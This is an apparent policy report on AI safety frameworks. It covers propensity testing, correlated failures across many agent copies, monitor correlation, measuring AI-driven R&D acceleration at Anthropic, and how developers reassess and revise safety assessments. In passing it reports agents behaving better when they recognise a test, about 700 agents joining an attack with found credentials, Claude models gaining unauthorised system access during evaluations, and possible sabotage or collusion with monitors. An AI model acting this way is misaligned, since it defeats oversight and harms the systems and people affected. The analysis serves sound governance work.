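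Developers usually assume the worst about a model's propensity to misbehave when deciding whether it needs safeguards, and count evidence of good behaviour afterwards. This order is sensible because propensity is harder to measure than capability. A capability test measures the best performance anyone can get out of a model, so one success is enough to show the capability exists, whereas a propensity test must measure how often the model misbehaves when nobody is pushing it to. The version that developers use for capability tests is unsuitable for this because its refusals have been removed.

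Rare behaviour also takes many runs to rule out. If an agent completes *n* runs without attempting harm, the upper limit on its true rate of attempts is about 3/*n*. A developer would need 300,000 clean runs to show that an agent attempts harm less than once in 100,000 tasks. The runs would have to resemble real work, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. A safety case for a capable agent should therefore rely more on oversight and restricted access than on the agent's record of clean runs.

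### Twelve hundred copies of one model

Suppose one agent run in 1,000 goes seriously wrong. A developer that starts 1,200 runs, about the number of agents that joined the message board in OpenAI's July incident, has to consider the whole group. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70

The independence assumption is doubtful, however. Copies of one model have the same weights, usually the same instructions and often similar tasks, so a situation that makes one copy go wrong will probably make others go wrong too. The table shows how much this matters. In each row, one run in 1,000 still goes wrong on average.

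| How the failures are related | Chance that any of 1,200 runs goes wrong | Average number that go wrong, if any do |
|---|---|---|
| Every run is independent | 70% | 1.7 |
| In 1% of batches, something makes each run fail with probability 10% | 1% | 120 |
| All copies always do the same thing | 0.1% | 1,200 |

Correlation makes trouble less frequent but much larger. Staff can probably shut down one or two misbehaving agents before much happens, but they may not manage 120 at once, especially if each is doing something slightly different. An evaluator who runs agents separately and finds a failure rate of 0.1% can't tell which row applies. To find out, the evaluator would have to repeat each situation many times and see whether the failures cluster.

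A large group of agents is likely to have at least one failure, and communication can spread that failure to the rest. In July, one agent found the credentials that let others into Hugging Face, and about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack. If the agents had failed independently at a rate of one in 1,000, only one or two would have failed.

The same problem affects AI monitors. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, only 1% of harmful actions will get past both. If they miss the same actions, 10% will get past both, and the second monitor adds nothing. Using a model from another company helps less than one might hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models and found that when two models both got a question from one leaderboard wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.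 If models chose wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would match only a third of the time.

### What appears only in groups

Some behaviour doesn't show up when evaluators test agents one at a time. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) put agents into groups of 24 to 200. In each round, two agents picked a name from a list and earned points if they picked the same one. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and didn't know that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a common name, and they could favour one name over another even when agents tested alone had no such preference.

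A shared preference for a name is harmless, and the game is very simple. But the result shows that a group of agents can be biased even when each agent is unbiased. A developer that tested each agent for bias and found none would have wrongly predicted that the group would be unbiased too.

Groups of agents can also be more capable than single agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reported that a team of smaller Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test of research tasks. Some of this gain came from extra computing, since multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. The source of the gain hardly matters for safety, because anyone who can pay for the tokens can get the improvement.

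Adding agents helps on some tasks and hurts on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. On financial analysis, which could be divided into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Agents that worked separately, with no check on their results, also amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for agents under a coordinator.

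A developer can't estimate how dangerous a group of agents is by applying a fixed correction to a single agent's score, because the effect of adding agents depends on the task. Agents can easily divide up a search for flaws in a large body of software, so a team might be much more dangerous than one agent. A team may have much less of an advantage in a long laboratory procedure where each step depends on the one before.

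The frameworks mention groups of agents in a few places. Meta says it may explore how risks arise when somebody splits a task among several models, and it assessed its multi-agent Muse Spark Contemplating separately. OpenAI counts an agent's collusion with the models meant to oversee it as one way of undermining safeguards. But most thresholds describe what "the model" can do, and a developer could comply with them all without testing 1,000 agents together. A better rule would require developers to test the group before any large run, with the same number of agents and the same ways of communicating as in the run itself.

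### Thresholds for automated research

The largest groups of agents may soon be the ones doing research inside AI companies. These agents could sabotage the training and safety testing of their successors. Even perfectly obedient agents could speed up AI development so much that new dangers appeared faster than people could deal with them. A threshold for this second danger has to describe the company as well as its models.

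| Developer | Lower or only threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation | None |
| OpenAI | Each researcher in effect gains a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
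| Google | Use of the model has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Models could do all the work of any team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
| Meta | New capabilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them (a loss-of-control scenario) | None |

Anthropic's wording is the most precise. A doubled pace means as much progress in one year as Anthropic would otherwise expect in two. In its example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The company compares the new pace with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

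Doubling researchers' output is a much lower threshold than doubling the rate of software progress. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a model of AI research in which that rate is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, where computing is the amount the company uses for experiments. In this model, if AI doubles research labour and computing stays fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double progress through labour alone, AI would have to multiply labour by about 3.5, because researchers still need to run experiments to learn which of their ideas work.

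Anthropic admits that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It revised the test in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision dealt with a case in which AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose good ideas became harder to find, which would have halved the usual pace of progress, but AI tools kept the pace normal. Anthropic wouldn't count this as a doubling, because overall progress would be no faster than before.

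OpenAI's Critical threshold requires much more acceleration than Anthropic's test. Its example is a new generation of model in four weeks, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A company moving at twice that pace would take ten weeks, so it could meet Anthropic's test and still be far from OpenAI's threshold. Google gives no number. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whereas its High threshold for self-improvement requires only security controls.

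Meta's scenario is the vaguest of these, but it describes the problem most directly. Doubling the pace of model development is dangerous if testing takes as long as before, and less so if testing speeds up too. A company could track this by comparing the time between significant new models with the time it needs to evaluate one properly.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff tried to measure how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*). A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

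METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends a good deal on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and they consist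 of tasks with clear answers, which are only part of what researchers do.

METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers at the company saw signs that it might soon be able to. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

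Tadepalli (2026) challenges the 80% figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, arguing that a company whose researchers had become more productive would also buy them more computing power for experiments, and that counting this brings AI's share below half. Under Greenblatt's formula, if AI doubles research labour and the company doubles its computing power for experiments, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. If some of the extra labour came from hiring, AI's share is lower still.

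This is partly a disagreement about what to credit to AI, since the company may have bought the extra computing because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test. The distinction matters for the threshold because Anthropic requires the doubling to be plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation and lists increased computing as a different cause. A share of 45% could still count as substantial, but Anthropic gives no figure for what counts.

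Readers can't resolve these questions from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is legitimate, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could make the danger worse, but the public must therefore take METR's word for much of the conclusion.

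METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during or before the study and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

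### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic had been more cautious in its August Risk Report. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, but that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

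METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had also criticised the previous report, from February, for relying on a weak survey of employees and for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

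The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure when the reasonable range is about 1.3 to 3. The August wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it made the estimate seem more certain than the private report did. Anthropic could have avoided this by publishing the range.

In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued from METR's report that the company seemed to have met it already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the unredacted report. Anthropic said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

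The policy allows this because Anthropic in effect counts a doubling that it observes "or expects". The rule makes sense because a company that waits until it has measured a doubled pace over a long period may find that the pace has increased again by the time it acts. The drawback is that a company's private forecast of its own models is harder for outsiders to check, at least in principle, than an observation.

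Meeting the threshold in advance also makes it unclear which model the rules now apply to. Under Anthropic's policy, a model is "highly capable" if the company concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. When a Risk Report covers such a model and omits important information, Anthropic must obtain an outside review. But the doubled pace describes the whole company's work, and Anthropic based its announcement partly on models it hadn't built yet, so the policy doesn't establish whether any current model is highly capable. Anthropic could resolve this by treating its most capable internal model as if it had crossed the threshold.

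Anthropic's promise to delay development is less likely to apply. It covers a highly capable model that Anthropic has or will soon have, so expecting to cross the threshold could be enough. But the promise also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. With several companies close to the frontier, Anthropic could meet the threshold for automated research without having to slow down. It plans other measures at that point, including ambitious security research and centralised logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of trouble.

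### Regulating the company or the model

If the most important facts concern a whole company, regulators could write rules for companies instead of models, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes. A law could apply to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development, rather than to any model that takes more than a certain amount of computing to train. The company's duties would cover its internal models, security and research practices, whether or not it releases anything.

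An entity rule, which places duties on the company, fits research agents well. The pace of research depends on staff, computing and workflows as well as models, so no test of a single model can measure it. The risk of sabotage depends on which systems the agents can reach and who monitors them. An entity rule would also prevent some arguments about when an update counts as a new model, because the company's duties would continue through every update.

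Tadepalli's argument suggests the same. If computing for experiments drives much of the acceleration, a government that wanted to slow it would have to limit the total computing a company uses for research, because a limit on each model's training run would not cover most of the experiments.

But people outside the company that makes a model may also be able to run it. When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, anyone could run it, including people who spend too little for any spending threshold to cover. Cursor built a leading coding agent on another company's open model, and somebody with much less money could fine-tune the same model for hacking. The risk of misuse still depends on what the particular model would let an attacker do, and that is the same whether its owner spends $10 million or $10 billion a year.

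A rule about models also gives everyone a definite decision to examine. A regulator can ask to see the evidence on biological weapons before a company releases a model. A general duty to run a safe company is harder to enforce, and a company with good procedures could meet it while still releasing a dangerous product. Rules about companies also depend heavily on access. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to reach an uncertain estimate that it could only partly explain in public, and a regulator with fewer experts would struggle to do the same for every large developer.

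A framework can cover both AI models and the companies that develop them. California's SB 53 defines frontier models by training compute and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover both its models and its actions as a company. It makes sense to govern misuse model by model, especially for models that outsiders can use or download, and to govern automated research, large groups of agents and sabotage at the company level.

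The law would need to specify what a developer must measure for the company-level part. Each quarter, every large developer could report the same few figures to an independent assessor: how fast its models are improving, how much computing its research uses, how much of that research agents do unsupervised, and how long a thorough safety evaluation takes. The assessor could publish a range and a trend for each company without revealing the methods behind them. Outsiders could then see whether development was moving faster than evaluation, even if nobody could say exactly when progress had doubled.

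## Keeping an assessment valid while the system changes

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models applies to October 2026. It will be out of date within months, and so will any safety assessment of a system that keeps changing. A developer can allow for this by attaching conditions to the assessment. It might conclude, for instance, that an agent is acceptably safe as long as:

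- its weights score within 5 points of the tested checkpoint on every test of dangerous capability
- it has no tools beyond the ones it had in the tests
- the filters against weapons requests run on all traffic
- no published scaffold raises its hacking score by more than the safety margin

An assessment from March still applies in June if all four conditions hold. If one has lapsed, the developer has to redo at least the part of the argument that depended on it.

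In 2025, Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and argued that its conclusion would also apply to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Someone still has to notice when a condition no longer holds. A developer can reassess the system on fixed dates or when certain events occur, or agree in advance which changes it may make without a new assessment.

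### Reassessment by date

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Its system cards come out with each model and mostly assess that model's capabilities. The Risk Reports add a judgment of the overall risk and, as GovAI points out, the reasoning behind decisions to proceed. In July 2026, Anthropic began allowing the reports to have a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, so that staff could be thorough without rushing to include very recent changes.

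A review on a fixed date doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change first. It eventually covers small updates, growing memories and better scaffolds, even if none of them seemed important at the time. It can also show that the tests have become less useful. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" of an unreleased model, Model 2, than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Tests become saturated gradually, so there may be no single event to prompt a review.

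The main drawback is that important events can occur between reports. The August report came out on the 14th and covered the period up to 15 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that, between those dates, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, on 4 August. A Risk Report may include such late news but doesn't have to cover it completely. Zvi remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now "seems like quite a while".

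Outside review takes even longer. METR published its review of part of the February report on 8 May. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, because both made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Zvi described the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as worth several ordinary releases.

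Anthropic's rule about significantly more capable models covers such cases because it requires a separate analysis before the next report. For example, one Anthropic system card has a section on how new results from biological tests affect the analysis in the latest Risk Report.

This rule covers large gains in capability, but not a new tool or a weaker filter. Anthropic promises to track noteworthy changes to the safeguards described in a Risk Report and to disclose them, generally in the next report.

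That can leave readers relying on a false condition for a long time. Anthropic uses filters to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters had not run on some contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were still off for those conversations, and disclosed the problem in August. Reviewing the argument more often might not have helped unless somebody also checked that the filters were running. A developer could automate that check by sending a forbidden test request through every route into the model each hour.

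### Reassessment by event

When OpenAI accepts a model's risks under its Frontier Governance Framework, it records the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For a model covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says it could have to update the safety report after further post-training, a serious incident, or new uses or integrations in its own systems that materially increase risk. It may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. Google monitors its models after release and can revise a safety case in response to what it finds.

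OpenAI's wording closely follows the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a model's risks would fail. The developer must update its report if it has good reason to think that something has "materially undermined" that justification, for example because a listed condition has come about or because the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (what it has access to and can act on) have materially changed. The Code's examples of what could cause such a change are "further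 post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute".

A developer may also have to update its report when the model hasn't changed. Under the Code, grounds for an update include new developments that suggest the old assessment was materially inaccurate. One such development could be a scaffold that makes a model with the same weights much more capable.

The Code is strictest about changes that developers make on purpose. If a deliberate change to a model requires an updated report, the developer must finish it and a full risk assessment "before the change is made available on the market". For other changes, the developer has a reasonable amount of time after becoming aware of the problem.

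As a backstop, the Code also requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. One exception applies if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed". OpenAI's version is looser, requiring only that the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". If post-training made a model more likely to deceive people but no more capable, OpenAI's exception would apply but the Code's wouldn't. OpenAI could then skip the six-month update unless somebody decided that the change had undermined the original justification.

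Event rules work best for changes that the developer makes itself, since it knows about them in advance. They work less well for accidents, because nobody can respond to an incident until somebody finds it. According to Zvi, Anthropic found its three incidents only through a large review of past evaluations, which it began after learning of the events at OpenAI.

Event rules also depend on what counts as "material", which is as hard to judge here as it is when a developer decides whether a modified model is a new one. According to the European Commission, the Code's signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the EU's AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently. The taskforce could collect real examples of changes and agree on which ones required an update.

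### A plan of permitted changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem with medical software. The first machine-learning devices it cleared typically used locked algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input and don't change with use. Locking is convenient for a regulator because the device used in the hospital stays the same as the one the regulator reviewed. But data and methods improve, and a manufacturer that must get separate authorisation for each significant change may leave an outdated algorithm in use.

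The FDA's answer was the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make pre-approved changes without separate authorisation (Foley & Lardner, *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*). Ropes & Gray (2024) suggest that the plans may be particularly useful for devices "designed to evolve over time". The FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2024, widened the scope from machine learning to AI-enabled software generally (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025).

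FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version of the guidance, recommends that a plan contain three things:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

For example, the plan for software that detects bleeding in brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners. After each retraining, the manufacturer would test the software on 1,000 scans never used for training. The manufacturer could release the update only if the software found at least 95% of the bleeds and raised false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy scans. The impact assessment would consider risks such as whether training on images from new scanners could make the software worse with old ones. The plan wouldn't cover retraining the software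 to detect tumours as well, because that would be a new intended use.

AI developers could set the test and its pass mark before they have an update to release. Once a company has a finished update and a launch date, its staff have a strong incentive to decide that a slightly worse result is immaterial, which is harder to do if the pass mark was set three months earlier.

The intended use is much harder to carry over to a general-purpose model. The scan software does one job, and doctors can establish the right answer for each test image, so a test can cover most of what matters. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses, and the developer forbids its most dangerous ones. Training that improves a model's debugging might also improve its hacking, and a test of debugging alone would miss this.

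A plan for a general-purpose model would therefore have to require that the tests supporting the original safety judgment be repeated after every permitted update. Those tests would still miss dangers that nobody had thought of, which is a bigger problem for a model with thousands of uses than for software that reads brain scans.

The FDA also reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. Under the current safety frameworks, an AI developer would approve its own plan. Publishing the plan in advance would at least let outsiders see whether the developer kept to it.

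Some AI products are closer to medical devices. A company that sells a travel-booking agent can specify the agent's tools, spending limit and access to customers' data, so it can write a fairly complete plan for the agent even if it couldn't write one for the underlying model.

### Three changes in one month

Suppose a company publishes an assessment of its office agent on 1 March. On 6 April it gives the agent a tool for running code on the company's servers. On 14 April it adds a memory store, and on 27 April it makes a minor update to the weights, which raises the agent's scores by about a point.

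On Anthropic's schedule, the next report would be due between 1 June and 1 September. The weight update is too small to require a separate analysis, and the tool and the memory store don't involve a new model. The company could test the changes earlier, but it wouldn't have to publish anything about them until the next report.

| Change | Reassessment by date | Reassessment by event (EU Code) | Plan of permitted changes |
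|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for running code | In the next report, up to 148 days later | Before launch, if the change is material | Not on the list of permitted tools, so a new assessment before launch |
| Memory store | In the next report, up to 140 days later | Before launch, if the change is material; later growth counts only if somebody notices a material effect | Permitted up to the size that the company has tested |
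| Minor weight update | In the next report, up to 127 days later | Probably no reassessment | Permitted if it passes the tests set in March |

The Code handles the tool best, since it names additional tools as an example and requires the work before launch. It handles the memory store less well. The launch is a clear event, but in the experiments with growing memories, agents became less safe through ordinary use, without any further decision by the developer. A plan could set a maximum size for the memory and require a new test before anyone raised that limit.

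The changes may also be riskier together. For example, the agent might read a document containing a hidden malicious instruction and save it as a useful procedure. Two weeks later, it might run the procedure as code because the new weights make it slightly less likely to reject suspicious instructions. The March version couldn't have done this, since it had neither the tool nor the memory. If the company judges each change separately, it might reasonably call all three immaterial and never test them together.

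The company can avoid this if, after each change, it compares the whole system with the one it assessed in March. It would test the agent with the tool, then with the tool and the memory, then with all three changes. The task becomes much larger if customers can choose which features to switch on. Ten optional features allow 1,024 combinations, so the company would have to test the riskiest and perhaps forbid some of the others.

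A sensible developer would use all three approaches. A plan can deal with frequent, routine changes such as small weight updates. Event rules are better for unusual changes and for outside news, such as an incident at another company. A reassessment on a fixed date can catch changes that the plan didn't cover and nobody noticed. Using all three takes more work, but a developer that has written down why it judged a system safe can often repeat only the tests that a change affects. The Code allows this because it doesn't require developers to duplicate parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

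### When the standard changes too

An assessment can also become outdated when the developer rewrites its framework. If a company found in March that a model was below a threshold, then reworded the threshold in May, "below the threshold" may no longer mean the same thing.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers change their frameworks without telling readers what they changed. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and anything each developer had published about its revisions, then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it affected a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn about it.

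Developers had published an account of the revisions for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. The accounts clearly identified 140 of them (36%). For another 134 (34%), they mentioned the commitment or the general type of commitment, but not what had changed or in which direction. They didn't identify the other 118 (30%) at all. The remaining four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

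The study found that 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to just under half, so the 75% figure doesn't measure how much the frameworks weakened overall. Developers' accounts of their changes failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

Google's threshold for automated AI research is one example. An earlier version referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", while the later one refers only to "historical rates". Google's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened", although this one had lost its only number. Google did better in its next revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, which strengthened more commitments than it weakened. Its account of the changes clearly identified just over half of them, the best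 result of the eight.

These figures depend on judgment. Claude models did the first round of coding, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. In a check on 50 cases, two other Claude models agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether an account mentioned a change at all, but only 76% of the time when they also had to separate clear mentions from partial ones. The finding that accounts omit about 30% of changes is therefore more reliable than the finding that they fail to identify 64% clearly. Zhu also stresses that omitting a change isn't evidence of intent to hide it.

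The simplest remedy is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions since October 2024, but not for the largest, the February 2026 rewrite. That revision contained 86 material changes, and Anthropic did not mention 27 of them in its account of the changes. California requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change a framework, and the EU's Code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu recommends listing every changed commitment, which neither California nor the Code requires.

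Developers need to be able to revise their rules. Zvi argues that if a company could never relax a rule, it would never adopt a strict one. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a company is about to cross the relevant threshold.

Even well-documented policy changes make assessments harder to compare. Between its Risk Reports of February and August 2026, Anthropic revised its policy four times. It reworded its threshold for automated research in April and July, and its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May. A reader who compares the two reports therefore has to work out how much of any difference in their conclusions comes from changes in the models and how much from changes in the policy.

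Each assessment should name the framework version it used. When a developer changes a threshold, it could assess its current models under both the old and new wording and publish both results. If a model had crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the developer would have to explain why the new wording was better.
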